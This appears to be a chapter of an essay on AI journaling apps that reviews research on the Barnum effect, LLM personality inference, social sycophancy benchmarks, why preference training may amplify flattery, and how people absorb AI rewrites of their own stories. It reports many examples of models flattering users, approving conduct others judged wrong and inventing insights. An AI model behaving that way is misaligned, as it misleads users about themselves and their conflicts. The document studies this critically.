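Dickson and Kelly object to the common view that people who accept these statements are gullible. Many of the statements are true, and people are right to accept those. The mistake is to conclude that the test, or the model, has revealed something particular to them.

People can often tell a general description from one specific to them if someone asks the right question. In a 1984 experiment that the review describes, participants rated a general profile as more accurate than their real test results but less individual. "Would this be less true of most people I know?" is therefore a better question to ask about an AI's insight than "Is this true of me?"

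### Feedback from an AI

Lee (2024), in *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction*, tested similar effects with feedback that supposedly came from an AI. 238 people answered questionnaires about astrology and personality and played a simulated investment game. They then read predictions about their future investing, attributed to an AI, to astrology and to personality psychology. The predictions were all fictitious, and were positive for half the participants and negative for the rest.

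People who received positive predictions rated them as more valid, reliable, useful and personalized than people who received negative predictions rated theirs. People who believed the astrological predictions also tended to believe the AI's, and a more analytical thinking style made no significant difference. However, the predictions were about future investing, so nobody could check them yet. People might be less willing to accept claims about a week they remember.

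In China, many people ask chatbots to tell their fortunes. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Divination by Prompt*, analyzed more than 23,000 posts and comments on the social media platform Xiaohongshu and interviewed 32 users and professional diviners. Among commenters who took a clear position, more believed in the readings than doubted them. They often called a reading accurate because parts of it fit their lives or later events seemed to confirm it.

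Some users tested the chatbots by repeating a question or putting it to several models. The same check makes sense for a diary. If one run finds a fear of failure and the next finds a fear of abandonment, the diary probably doesn't establish either. Agreement between runs proves less, because two models can fall back on the same general pattern.

A person's feeling that a claim about them is accurate is therefore weak evidence for the claim. Their agreement supports it only to the extent that they would have rejected it if it were wrong. When 38 out of 39 people accept the same sentence, we learn almost nothing about another person from the fact that they accept it too.

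### What models can infer correctly

Not every inference is a disguised horoscope, and two studies from 2026 compared models' inferences with people's answers to established questionnaires.

Matšenas, Lello and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Assess Personality?*, had 33 people hold 20 short conversations with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each conversation began with a question, such as how the person had handled a recent mistake, chosen to bring out one of the Big Five personality traits. A separate model read the transcripts and scored the traits. The participants then filled in a standard 50-item questionnaire.

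The correlations between the two sets of scores ranged from 0.38 for agreeableness to 0.58 for extraversion, so the two methods share between 14 and 34 percent of their variation (the square of the correlation). This agreement is well above chance but much too weak to treat the methods as interchangeable. The paper cites earlier work in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 inferred the same traits from Facebook posts, with correlations of about 0.3.

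The participants rated both profiles about 4 out of 5 for accuracy. These ratings did not differ significantly even for agreeableness and extraversion, where the profiles' scores did. The participants found two somewhat different profiles about equally accurate, which is another reason not to rely on a person's feeling that a profile is accurate.

The sample was small and mostly young and educated, and everyone did the conversations before the questionnaire. Diaries are also a harder source than these conversations, which were designed to reveal the five traits, so an app that builds a Big Five profile from journal entries, as Mindsera does, would probably do worse.

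The second study, *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026), used conversations that were closer to a diary. Twenty people in their twenties chatted about their daily lives with a chatbot called Day, sending about 159 messages each over several weeks. They also completed a 57-item survey of 19 personal values, such as achievement, tradition and care for nature. A model then predicted their survey answers from the chats.

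The predictions correlated moderately with the real answers (about 0.58). On the survey's six-point scale, 30.1 percent were exactly right and 63.6 percent were within one point. The 63.6 percent is less impressive given that two numbers picked at random from one to six are within one point of each other 44 percent of the time. When participants compared two unlabeled charts of their values, 15 of the 20 preferred the one based on their own survey answers to the model's.

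One man had rated the security and stability of his country 5 out of 6. The model gave it a 2 because the subject had never come up in the chats, which it treated as a sign that he didn't care about it. When he read the model's fluent explanation, he began to doubt his own answer and agree with the model: "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it."

In another case, the model used a cheap kebab lunch as evidence that a man did not care about wealth. He had rated wealth 5 out of 6, and he called the reasoning "super forced".

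The model was not always at fault. One woman realized that she had misread some of the survey questions, and the man who had doubted his answer about national security said that his wish to be rich "leaks through in my chat". People can be wrong about themselves or flatter themselves when they answer a questionnaire, so the models may have been closer to the truth in some of the disagreements that are counted against them in these studies.

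Still, moderate accuracy on broad traits and values is little evidence that a specific insight is correct. A neuroticism score, for example, measures how prone someone is to worry and other negative emotions, not whether they were afraid on a particular day or what they were afraid of.

### Which inferences people accept

People may also object to an accurate inference. For *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (May 2026), Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues built a tool that draws inferences from people's ChatGPT histories and links each one to the messages behind it. Eighteen regular users rated 215 inferences about themselves.

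The 18 participants rated 77.2 percent of the inferences as accurate, and their average comfort was 4.0 out of 5. Most were more curious than upset, and one compared the experience to reading a journal. But 14 were uncomfortable with at least one inference.

Each participant picked about half of the inferences because they stood out, and the tool added others that it classified as especially sensitive, so the 77 percent is not an accuracy rate for ChatGPT's inferences in general. The ratings are also subject to the Barnum effect, though the links to the original messages gave participants firmer evidence to check than Forer's students had.

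Inferences caused the most discomfort when they were both intrusive and surprising. These 23 inferences had an average comfort rating of 1.74, compared with 3.17 for those that were intrusive but expected. One woman, reading that she might be socially isolated, said, "Oh, my God, it knows." She didn't dispute the inference, but she hadn't expected the system to draw it from her earlier conversations.

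Participants also thought 23 of the 166 accurate inferences were not useful for the system to know. One participant used ChatGPT mainly for work and saw no need for it to remember anything about family or emotions. People who give an app their diary have presumably accepted that it will read about their feelings, so they may raise this objection less often.

Another 22 inferences were both inaccurate and uncomfortable. For example, one participant had pasted a job description into a chat, and the tool treated a detail from it as a fact about that person. It also treated another participant's single request as a lasting habit. Similar errors could easily occur with a journal if the writer copied out a song lyric or mentioned one sleepless night.

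Whether participants accepted an inference also depended on who would use it. They were fairly comfortable with the AI company using it to improve their conversations (3.75 out of 5), but much less comfortable with its use by advertisers (2.58) or outside services that act on the user's behalf (2.34). A diarist might welcome a guess about their fears in a private reflection but object if it shaped the ads they saw.

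### "Afraid of not being good enough"

The reflection's claim about fear closely resembles two of the statements that nearly all of Forer's students accepted. Fearing that you aren't good enough is much like being critical of yourself, and "underneath" implies that the person looks confident but is insecure, as the astrology book's statement did. The writer would probably agree with the claim, but Dan, who got the job, might well agree too if it were about him.

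MirageBench would class the claim as over-inference. It is a stereotype if it rests on how people usually feel after losing a job to someone they know, and a fabrication otherwise. It may still be true, since the fear is common and the writer had just had a disappointment. But the entry supports it no more than it supports the claim that the writer needed the money, or thought the interviewers had chosen badly.

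A model can also misread more direct evidence. One of the women who chatted with Day wrote, "I literally exist as if I'm embarrassed to exist." From this and similar remarks, the model predicted with 95 percent confidence that she would rate the importance of never being shamed 6 out of 6. She rated it 3 and explained, "I don't really care about what other people think of me." Her embarrassment came from within, but the model interpreted it as concern about other people's opinions.

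In this week's entry, the diarist wrote "I was fine about it, mostly", from which we can reasonably infer only that part of them minded. If an earlier entry had said "They'll see through me at the interview", we could also reasonably infer a fear of not being good enough, but the diarist has written nothing nearly as revealing.

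## Flattery in reflections

The reflection on the week's diary describes the writer kindly before ending with an invented fear. The writer agreed to visit their mother, then didn't go and made an excuse, which the reflection calls "a healthy boundary".

Flattering a diarist is a form of social sycophancy, a model's tendency to protect or improve the user's image of themselves. Early research on AI sycophancy dealt mainly with agreement on matters of fact, such as whether Nice is the capital of France. Diaries contain few claims like that, so a model flatters a diarist by describing their conduct and character favorably, and nobody can look up whether the description is accurate.

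### Four ways to support someone

People use "validating" for at least four different things a reflection can do. The table applies each to the missed visit.

| What the reflection does | Example | Support in the entry |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledges a feeling | "You may have felt uneasy about not going." | Weak. Saturday's lines name no feeling, though "which it was" might hint at one. |
| Agrees with the writer's account | "The car was making a noise, so you couldn't go." | Partial. The noise was real, but the entry gives it as what the writer told their mother, not as the reason. |
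| Approves of what the writer did | "You were right to put yourself first." | None. The writer doesn't defend the decision. |
| Praises who the writer is | "You're someone who knows your own limits." | None. |

A listener can acknowledge a feeling, agree with a claim or approve of an action without doing the others. A friend can acknowledge that you are furious with your sister without agreeing that she cheated you, or agree that she did and still think you were wrong to shout at her. Acknowledging a feeling the writer expressed is ordinary faithful reflection, but approval and praise add a judgment unless the writer made it first.

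The model called the missed visit "a healthy boundary", which expresses approval but doesn't match the writer's account. The writer never claimed to have set a boundary, so the model added this more favorable explanation itself.

### Comparing models with people

*Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced ELEPHANT, a benchmark for this kind of flattery. It builds on the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of "face", the self-image a person wants to keep up in front of others. The paper's final version, *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026), covers 11 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash. The models answered 3,027 requests for personal advice that people had already answered. GPT-4o labeled both sets of answers, and its labels matched those of human annotators at least 83 percent of the time.

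| What the answer does | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Validates the user's feelings or perspective | 72% | 22% |
| Accepts the user's framing without questioning it | 88% | 60% |
| Avoids direct guidance | 84% | 21% |

Some of the gap in validation between models and people is ordinary kindness. A married woman with a baby asked how to be more confident in making friends, and a person told her to join a group for mothers. DeepSeek's model began by telling her that her feelings were completely normal. The researchers count this as validation but accept that it may be helpful. The measure of indirectness poorly suits reflections because it treats hedging as a fault, while a counselor hedges to show that they are guessing.

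Approval of what someone did is harder to excuse as politeness. The 2025 version used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. When the forum had judged a writer to be at fault, the models said the writer was not at fault 42 percent of the time on average. One writer had left bags of trash on a tree branch in a park without bins, and GPT-4o called their intention to clean up "commendable".

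These models might have applied different moral standards from Reddit's voters. To rule this out, Cheng and colleagues took 1,591 posts whose writers the forum had judged not to be at fault and had GPT-4o retell each story from the other party's side. A model with consistent standards should not clear both parties, but on average the models did so in 48 percent of the pairs. The rate was 15 percent for Claude and Gemini, 22 percent for GPT-5, and 68 percent for the small Llama 3. GPT-4o's retellings may have made some of the wrongdoers more sympathetic, which would make clearing both parties more reasonable. *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* (Wang, 2026) extended the test to DeepSeek R1, which reasons before it answers, and found that it cleared both parties less often.

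### What readers recognize as flattery

ELEPHANT's categories came from theory. Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026), in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, instead worked out which behaviors go together in people's perceptions. Across three studies, 877 people each read a conversation between a user and a chatbot and rated the chatbot on a list of statements. Eight statements survived, in three groups:

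- uncritical agreement, such as supporting the user's viewpoint and not questioning their assumptions
- obsequiousness, such as excessive flattery and eagerness to please
- excitement, such as enthusiasm about the conversation

Chatbots instructed to flatter scored higher on excitement, obsequiousness and uncritical agreement. Readers also tended to see the more sycophantic chatbots as more empathetic. They liked excitement and disliked obsequiousness, but their reactions to uncritical agreement were mixed. Flattery that avoids gushing may therefore do little to lower a reader's opinion of a model. For example, "You set a healthy boundary with your mother" would probably score low on obsequiousness because it is calm and sounds professional.

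The scale measures how a conversation looks to an outsider, who may not know whether the user deserved the support. A chatbot that agrees with a user scores higher on uncritical agreement even when the user is right.

### Excessive praise

Praise needs its own measure because a model can disagree with someone and still call them brilliant. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, published one in June 2026. It rests on a subtraction:

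excess praise = praise given − praise warranted

Praise below the warranted amount counts as zero excess. The warranted amount rises with the quality of what the user said and falls as the user's expected ability rises, so a five-year-old warrants more praise for simple arithmetic than an engineer does. The measure also separates praise for the person ("you're brilliant"), the process ("you thought this through") and the outcome ("a strong argument"). Most of the praise the researchers found was for the outcome.

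They tested four models with invented users. The table gives the percentage of responses with excessive praise.

| Model | All tasks | Moral reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.0 | 41.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1 | 53.9 |
| Qwen3 30B | 29.0 | not stated |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 32.3 | 67.7 |

Claude overpraised in only 0.3 percent of responses about chemistry, where answers are right or wrong. When a user gave a shallow reason in answer to a moral question, Claude called it "a strong, nuanced answer that most people would not arrive at naturally". It also found a "poetic, contemplative quality" in a meaningless sentence about the universe being "the ground of a jumble of balance".

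The models were most likely to overpraise insight. Praise for being perceptive, nuanced or profound appeared in 19.5 to 44.0 percent of responses, depending on the model, and nearly all of it was excessive (17.2 to 43.0 percent of responses). Praise for succeeding at a task was excessive far less often.

Adding "What do you think?" to the user's message also raised the rate, from 20.4 to 37.7 percent for Qwen and from 10.0 to 13.9 percent for Claude. For GPT-5.4, it rose from 7.1 to 15.2 percent, which doesn't fit the overall rate of 15.1 percent. People who give a model their journal usually ask it something similar.

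The formula is hard to apply to diaries, because a missed visit has no quality score. Even for the benchmark's simpler material, two experienced schoolteachers agreed only moderately on which praise was excessive (a kappa of 0.581, where 1 is perfect agreement).

### Why models flatter

The usual explanation for flattery is preference training, which rewards answers that people like. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes the mechanism in two steps. If the people who rate answers favor those that agree with the user, the reward model, which scores answers during training, learns to score agreement higher. Training a chatbot to get high scores can then make it agree more than the raters' original bias would suggest.

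Cheng and colleagues found a small bias of this kind. In three collections of answers to requests for advice, 38 percent of the preferred answers validated the user, compared with 33 percent of the rejected ones. Raters showed no significant preference for answers that accepted the user's framing.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, November 2026) challenged the usual explanation. The study used three small models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training: first learning to predict text, then learning to imitate example answers, and finally preference training. The table gives each model's average over four of ELEPHANT's rates, in percent.

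| Model | After learning to predict text | After imitating example answers | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 |

Nearly all of the increase came before preference training. Results on two other sycophancy benchmarks were more mixed, but preference training raised the score in only four of the nine total comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. The models already accepted users' framing at high rates after the first stage, which fits the finding that raters don't reward accepting it.

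This doesn't rule out human preferences as a cause. Larger models that had already been through preference training wrote many of the example answers, so the small models may have copied its effects. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that sycophantic agreement can pass from one model to another even through neutral training data. Nobody outside the big companies can repeat Yang and colleagues' test on a leading model, because the companies don't release versions from the intermediate stages of training.

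Pleasing the user can't be the whole cause of upbeat reflections anyway, since models also find resilience in life stories they summarize for researchers.

### Effects on how people judge themselves

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments on flattering advice with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being the person Reddit voters had judged to be wrong in a dispute, then read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, participants spent eight turns discussing a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either approved or disapproved of their actions.

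Afterwards, they rated from 1 to 7 how right they thought they had been and how willing they were to make amends, for example by apologizing. The table shows how much higher or lower each average rating was with the approving reply.

| Experiment | Participants | "In the right" | Willing to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, reply in a warm or neutral style | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
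| Imagined dispute, reply labeled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effect was smaller for real conflicts, as expected when people can rely on their own memories. But a full-point shift in how right someone feels is large for one short conversation.

About 75 percent of participants who had received disapproving replies apologized or admitted fault when they wrote to the other person in the dispute, compared with 50 percent of those who had received approving ones. One possible reason is that the approving replies mentioned the other person and their point of view less often.

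Neither a neutral tone nor a label identifying the reply as AI-generated significantly changed these effects. The effects were stronger among people who thought their adviser was objective. This is a concern for journaling apps because they often present reflections next to charts and percentages, which can make the reflections seem objective.

Participants also rated the approving replies 9 to 15 percent higher in quality and were more willing to come back for advice. A company that judges its AI by ratings and repeat visits would therefore keep the flattery.

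The experiments had no neutral group, which is their main weakness. They compared approval with disapproval, so some of the difference may come from criticism making people feel worse about themselves. In the live chats, nobody knew who had been at fault, so some people who came away believing they were right may have been. The researchers also measured what people intended or wrote just after the advice, not whether they later made up with anyone.

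Cheng and colleagues considered a neutral reply but found that people often took it as approval. The same could happen when an AI summarizes a diary entry. "You didn't go to your mother's, and you told her the car was making a noise" is a neutral summary, but a writer who feels guilty might read it as permission.

### How much validation people judge best

People don't simply prefer more flattery. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (Yu and Rau, 2026), participants read about conflicts at work or in private life, each with an AI reply that was critical, neutral, mildly supportive, flattering, or extremely flattering. The study kept 1,003 valid questionnaires.

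Readers trusted the AI most and found it most competent when its replies were neutral or mildly supportive, and both ratings fell once it began to flatter. They found critical replies the least warm and mildly supportive ones generally the warmest. The exception was conflicts in personal relationships, where perceived warmth rose again at the most extreme level of flattery. Readers may have felt that the AI was on their side.

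Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments rated approving replies higher, which seems inconsistent with these results, but they saw only approving or disapproving replies and none in between. In addition, Yu and Rau's participants read about prepared conflicts, and flattery is probably easier to spot when it concerns someone else's quarrel. They rated how much they trusted the replies, and the replies they trusted most may not have judged the conflict best.

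Yu and Rau also had ten models from 2026 respond to 20 real conflicts, then had the same models score all the responses for sycophancy. GLM 5.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Doubao Seed 1.8 scored highest, with averages above 4.3. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored lowest, and GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6 were in between. In 2025, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash was the least sycophantic model on ELEPHANT. The two tests measure different things, but a good result for one of a company's models doesn't guarantee a good result for the next.

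Personal conflicts drew more validation from the models than conflicts at work did, and a diary is mostly about personal life.

### Cold and harsh reflections

A reflection can also give too little support. "You did not make the visit you had agreed to" is accurate, but few people would want to read it. "You let your mother down and lied to her about the car" is harsher than the entry, and the claim about lying is false because the car was making a noise.

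*LCAM* (Reani and Tian, 2026), a conceptual framework for judging conversations with AI, calls too little support "underfit" and too much "overreach". The reflection on the diary does both. It congratulates the writer on the missed visit, where they asked for nothing, and describes losing the job to Dan as having "celebrated a friend's success". The writer comes closest to admitting a feeling in "I was fine about it, mostly", but the reflection doesn't acknowledge the disappointment behind those words.

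Telling a model not to flatter can produce the opposite fault. When Cheng and colleagues instructed models to be less validating, the models stopped reassuring people even when reassurance was appropriate. Adding "when it is appropriate to do so" didn't help much, because the models tended to apply the instruction to every message or to none.

With that wording, GPT-4o accepted the user's framing in only about 2 percent of the requests for advice, while the people who answered the same requests accepted it in 60 percent. So in more than half of the requests, it challenged a framing that a person had accepted. On a separate set of statements, such as "I think my partner doesn't care about me", the instruction raised GPT-4o's acceptance rate from 84 percent to about 98 percent. A large Llama model given the same instruction accepted none of them.

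Retraining can overshoot too. A small Llama model validated users 59 percentage points more often than people did. After retraining to reduce this, it validated them 12 points less often than people did.

These figures don't measure how many of the objections were unfair, so we can't use them to estimate how often a model invents a fault. But asking a model for honest criticism pushes it to find something, much as asking for an insight does.

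### Hearing only one side

A reflection can be faithful to a diary, neither flattering nor harsh, and still be unfair to someone else. Suppose Monday's entry had read, "Mum went on about the house again, as if I had nothing better to do." The summary "Your mother keeps pestering you about the house" is close to the entry, and a checker with only the diary might well pass it, even if the mother had rung because the roof was leaking.

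In the paired Reddit stories, models readily adopted whichever account they received, accepting both sides' framing in 76 percent of pairs on average. GPT-5 cleared both parties in only 22 percent of pairs when it had to give a one-word verdict, but accepted both framings in 81 percent in its ordinary replies. It could often tell the two sides apart, but seldom questioned either account unless it had to choose. A reflection on a diary resembles the ordinary replies because it doesn't require a verdict.

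The mother might also keep a diary, with an entry that reads, "Saturday: Made lunch for two. Car trouble, apparently." A model could easily tell her that she had shown great patience with an unreliable child. Mother and child would then each have a reflection that put them in the right, and perhaps less reason to call each other.

Counselors usually hear one side too, but they can ask what the mother said. A model writing a weekly summary can at least attribute the complaint to the writer, with "you felt she was going on about the house" rather than "she keeps pestering you." The diary is good evidence of how the writer felt, but the second wording makes a claim about the mother's behavior.

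Defending the absent person can also be unfaithful. "Your mother was probably lonely and hurt" is as much an invention as the fear of not being good enough. Someone who writes that a relative treats them badly may also be right. In the actual entry, the mother rings about the house and later hears about the car, which isn't enough to tell whether she had asked for too much. Agreement that feeds a delusion is a more serious problem, and belongs with the question of when a model should go beyond the person's account.

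## How people take up an AI's version of their story

Someone who reads an AI's account of their life can reject it, correct it, or start using it as their own. For example, an AI might wrongly describe something in a person's diary as "a healthy boundary." The error does little harm if the diarist laughs at the phrase, but if they repeat it to a friend a month later, it has become part of how they tell the story.

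### Asking a chatbot for a portrait

In *Political sense-making in "individual" human-technology-world relations*, Longo and Kudina (2026) discuss blog posts and a Reddit thread by people who had asked an AI to describe them. One blogger, Chandler, got a flattering description of himself as eloquent, reflective and curious, and said it "sounded like me without being about me". He thought ChatGPT had picked up the tone of their chats more than the facts of his life. Another, Smith, found that the AI could only "connect dots I had already placed". A third had to tell the AI that he was a writer, not a photographer.

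The philosophers Longo and Kudina describe how people typically respond to an AI's portrait of them. At first the fluent, approving text makes users feel seen. Then something in it seems wrong or generic, and correcting it makes them put into words what they think of themselves. Some post the portrait online, where others compare it with their own. Eventually they learn how to prompt the model and what to expect from it, and this becomes a habit.

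The chapter uses these cases to answer critics who fear that algorithms will replace introspection. It argues that an inaccurate portrait gives people something to argue with, and that arguing with it is a kind of self-examination. Chandler's post supports this, but the choice of cases favors the argument. People who blog about an AI's portrait of them have usually thought about it, while those who read theirs, agreed and wrote nothing left no record to study. The cases show that some people push back, but not how many. The claim about habits has the least support, because most of the examples describe a single encounter.

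People who share an AI's portrait of them can find out whether it fits others just as well. One Reddit user called ChatGPT's description "basically everyone on Reddit", and Forer's students could have made the same discovery by reading each other's sketches. People are less likely to share an AI's reflections on their diaries, so they seldom get this check.

### A more hopeful version of the same event

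In *Rewriting the Self*, Yang, Yessenbayev and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when people read a changed version of something they have just written. In the summer of 2024, 28 people wrote for 10 to 15 minutes about a recent stressful experience, as if in a journal. All but one were graduate students, recruited through universities in the northeastern United States. All were 34 or younger, and none reported a current mental health diagnosis. GPT-4o, now an old model, then rewrote each account in the first person.

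The rewriting followed a therapy technique called cognitive reframing, in which someone examines a harsh thought and replaces it with a more balanced one. The model listed the writer's thoughts and feelings, looked for distortions such as all-or-nothing thinking, challenged them, and worked the revised thoughts back into the text. Participants saw only the final version.

The model was prompted to preserve the writer's style and the essence of the content, but also to make the text "more positive, motivating". The study therefore tests how people react when a model changes the meaning of their story on purpose, rather than how faithfully a model summarizes.

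Participants answered the same questions after writing their own account and again after reading the model's.

| What they rated | Scale | Average change | Share who moved in that direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative feelings | 1–5 | −0.61 | 60.7% |
| Positive feelings | 1–5 | +0.05 | 32.1% |
| Intensity of the emotion | 1–10 | −1.39 | 75.0% |
| The text represents my current self | 1–5 | −1.29 | 67.9% |
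| The text represents the self I aspire to | 1–5 | +0.61 | 53.6% |
| The text is my own writing | 1–5 | −1.93 | 78.6% |

Most people felt less bad, but hardly any more inspired or determined. They also thought the new text was better than their own at describing who they wanted to be, but much worse at describing who they were.

The study had no control group, so the relief is hard to attribute to the model. Participants first rated their feelings just after dwelling on something stressful, when those feelings were probably near their worst. A few minutes' rest, or rereading their own account, might also have helped.

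The large fall in ownership is less surprising than it looks, because participants were asked whether the text was their own writing after a model had just rewritten it. Six of the 28 reported no fall at all, which is more striking. The fall in how well the text fit their current self is more informative than the fall in ownership, because a text by someone else can still describe you well.

### What participants wanted back

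After giving these ratings, participants could highlight, strike out or edit parts of the new version while explaining their reasons aloud. The figures in the table are therefore for the uncorrected text.

Some edits corrected clear misreadings, including one participant's change to a passage about five "enjoyable hours" with someone. Other participants objected that the model made them sound too sure of themselves. It wrote "commit to embrace my unique identity and values" for one person, who explained that committing is hard and that they wouldn't feel confident saying this aloud. A student who felt cut off from academic life found the model's suggestions about online forums and local meetups valid, but said they would never write that way.

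The most serious complaint was about the shape of the story. One woman had described her worry in detail, with metaphors, to capture a tension that lasted until the last moment. The model compressed this into a story with a happy ending. She said it had "smoothed over all the jagged parts I wanted to keep".

Her complaint fits van Nuenen's finding that newer models make narrators sound as if they have already made sense of events. But GPT-4o had instructions to be positive, so we can't infer from her case how often a model would do this when asked only to summarize.

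For some people, the optimism made things worse. A man whose visa status kept him from visiting his family read that he could "find ways to stay connected and supported", and dismissed it as "empty talk". Describing the person someone would like to be can also remind them that they aren't that person. Another participant said the positive version made "my dark side seem even darker".

Small words could also help a person feel understood. One participant was amazed that the model had written "often" where "I don't" would have been too absolute, and said that feeling understood made the problem seem smaller. The same person objected elsewhere that the model was "putting words in my mouth". The diarist who wrote "I was fine about it, mostly" might react either way to a reflection, depending on whether it kept "mostly".

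### Whose voice it seems to be

Yang and colleagues distinguish three ways their interview participants understood the rewritten text. Some saw it as a mirror of their own thoughts. Others felt that it came from another, more positive version of themselves, which could be inspiring or alienating. Still others judged it as they would a stranger's advice, including one who said they didn't care what an AI thinks, "because it doesn't think".

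The researchers suggest that people's responses depend on how closely the text resembles them. This is plausible, but the researchers didn't test it by varying the resemblance. Several participants also appear in more than one category, so the categories seem to describe reactions to particular passages better than types of people.

Some participants found suggestions easier to accept when they were written as "I", in the participant's own voice. One, who had met judgmental mental health professionals, said it felt like hearing his own thoughts. But when the text began to include tasks for them, another participant reacted by asking, "Why are you trying to be me?" A third would have accepted advice from a separate voice, but not from one presented as their own.

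When an app generates a diary entry from a conversation, as Day One does, the entry is written as "I", so someone reading it later can't tell from the grammar who chose the words. A weekly review addressed to "you" at least keeps the writer and the model distinct.

The model described one woman's past relationship as "beneficial". She said she had never thought of it that way, but she found the word useful and kept using it to think about the relationship. The word may have named something she already half knew, or it may have given her a new opinion of the relationship. We can't tell which from her feeling that the word fit.

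### Following the model's feelings

In the Yang study, the model worked on a finished account. An earlier system, DiaryMate, suggested sentences while people were still writing. Kim, Shin and colleagues (2024) gave it to 24 university students in South Korea for ten days. It used HyperCLOVA, a Korean language model of the GPT-3 era. Users could enter keywords or ask for a next sentence, then choose from up to five suggestions.

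The students wrote 215 entries and asked for suggestions 932 times. In 434 cases, a little under half, they put a suggested sentence into their diary. Many of these sentences supplied more than wording, such as "I blamed myself and regretted being so emotional", which states a feeling and a judgment of it.

Some students found that the AI's suggestions dominated their writing. One said that she began with her own thoughts and emotions, but after reading the AI's sentences, "I forgot my feelings and followed what AI said". She also noticed that the AI suggested closing sentences when she wanted to go deeper. Another said that, compared with her ordinary journal, her DiaryMate entries sometimes read like "someone else's story".

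This may be because several students reasoned that the model had learned from real people's writing, so its sentences showed how people feel in such situations. One used the model to check whether her thoughts were common. Someone unsure what they felt could easily take the usual reaction as a guide to their own.

Other students used the suggestions more cautiously, comparing them with their own feelings without adopting them. One student put the AI's sentences in quotation marks so that the journal would remain her own writing. Students who asked for more suggested sentences tended to write longer entries, and the number of suggestions they inserted didn't explain the extra length. The suggestions may have prompted them to write more, or students with more to say may have asked more often.

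Kim and colleagues don't report how many students lost track of their feelings, and the clearest evidence comes from one or two interviews. HyperCLOVA is also far weaker than current models. A better model would presumably suggest fewer obviously wrong sentences, which could make its suggestions easier to follow without noticing.

### Making the text one's own

*Augmentiary* examined a system that used GPT-4o to rewrite finished diary entries. Eight people who regularly kept diaries tried it over three days. They could choose among five perspectives, such as realistic, optimistic or accepting, and five tones. In the paper's illustration, a writer who is just trying to keep their head above water gets the added line "But maybe this is what perseverance looks like?"

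Participants usually rejected additions that distorted the facts or didn't sound like them, but they accepted some claims that weren't in their entries. One had written about not feeling sleepy, and the system suggested that this could be a sign of overwork. The participant hadn't considered that and came to think it might be true. They may be right, but a line about not feeling sleepy is weak evidence of overwork.

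Another participant kept a sentence about feeling proud of having changed, explaining that it "actually influenced me, so I just put it in like that". If reading the sentence made them proud, a claim that was unsupported when the AI wrote it had become true by the time they saved it. It was still inaccurate as a record of how they felt when they wrote the entry, and someone rereading the diary next year won't be able to tell whether the pride came before or after the AI's sentence.

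Three participants who reviewed the additions and chose among them came to see the result as their own story. Two others felt the same when the facts were right and the text matched what they meant. Two participants who engaged very little did not come to see the result as their own story.

This may help explain the large fall in ownership in the Yang study, where participants gave their ratings before they could edit anything. The cause could also run the other way, with people putting more effort into entries that already mattered to them. With eight participants, the study can't separate these explanations.

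Editing is a safeguard against errors, but if it does create a sense of ownership, someone who corrects three words in a reflection may also come to regard the rest as theirs. The writer of the week's diary, for example, might change "a friend's success" to "Dan's success" and leave "a healthy boundary" as it is.

### Forgetting where an idea came from

Psychologists distinguish remembering something from remembering where it came from, such as whether you thought of it yourself or heard it from someone else. According to the leading theory, people often work out the source from other details they recall, such as the effort of thinking the idea up or the place where they read it. When those details are thin, they rely on weaker cues, such as how familiar the idea feels or how easily it comes to mind. An AI's text is fluent and may appear in the same window as the person's own, so the person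 has few details for telling the two apart.

In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 184 adults in Britain and the United States. Each participant came up with short ideas for eight problems, such as how to reduce plastic waste in the oceans, and then wrote a sentence explaining each idea. They did half of each task alone and half with a chatbot. With the chatbot, they could only paste in its text and delete parts of it, so the words were the AI's.

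About six days later, participants saw the sentences again, mixed with new ones. For each sentence they remembered working on, they said where the idea and the sentence had come from. The table gives the estimated percentage of correct answers.

| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Right about the idea | Right about the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92.4 | 91.5 |
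| AI | Participant | 37.7 | 79.0 |
| Participant | AI | 64.0 | 80.0 |
| AI | AI | 79.3 | 89.2 |

When the AI had supplied an idea and the participant had put it into words, participants claimed about six in ten of the AI's ideas as their own, so they were right less often than the 50 percent expected from guessing. Their average confidence in these answers was 80 out of 100, compared with 85 when they had done everything themselves. Among these answers, the more confident ones were slightly less likely to be right.

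The test probably contributed to the result because it showed people their sentence but not the original idea. They saw their own wording and reasonably concluded that the idea was theirs too. But a diarist rereading an old entry is in much the same position, seeing their own sentence with no reminder of what prompted it.

The main reason for caution about Zindulka and colleagues' results is that the material was problem-solving, not autobiography. Few people have a personal stake in who thought of a way to reduce plastic waste. A diarist can compare an AI's claim with memories of the week, which could make it easier to recall that the claim came from the AI. But people may more easily mistake an idea for their own when it is about themselves. We can't tell from these results which effect is stronger.

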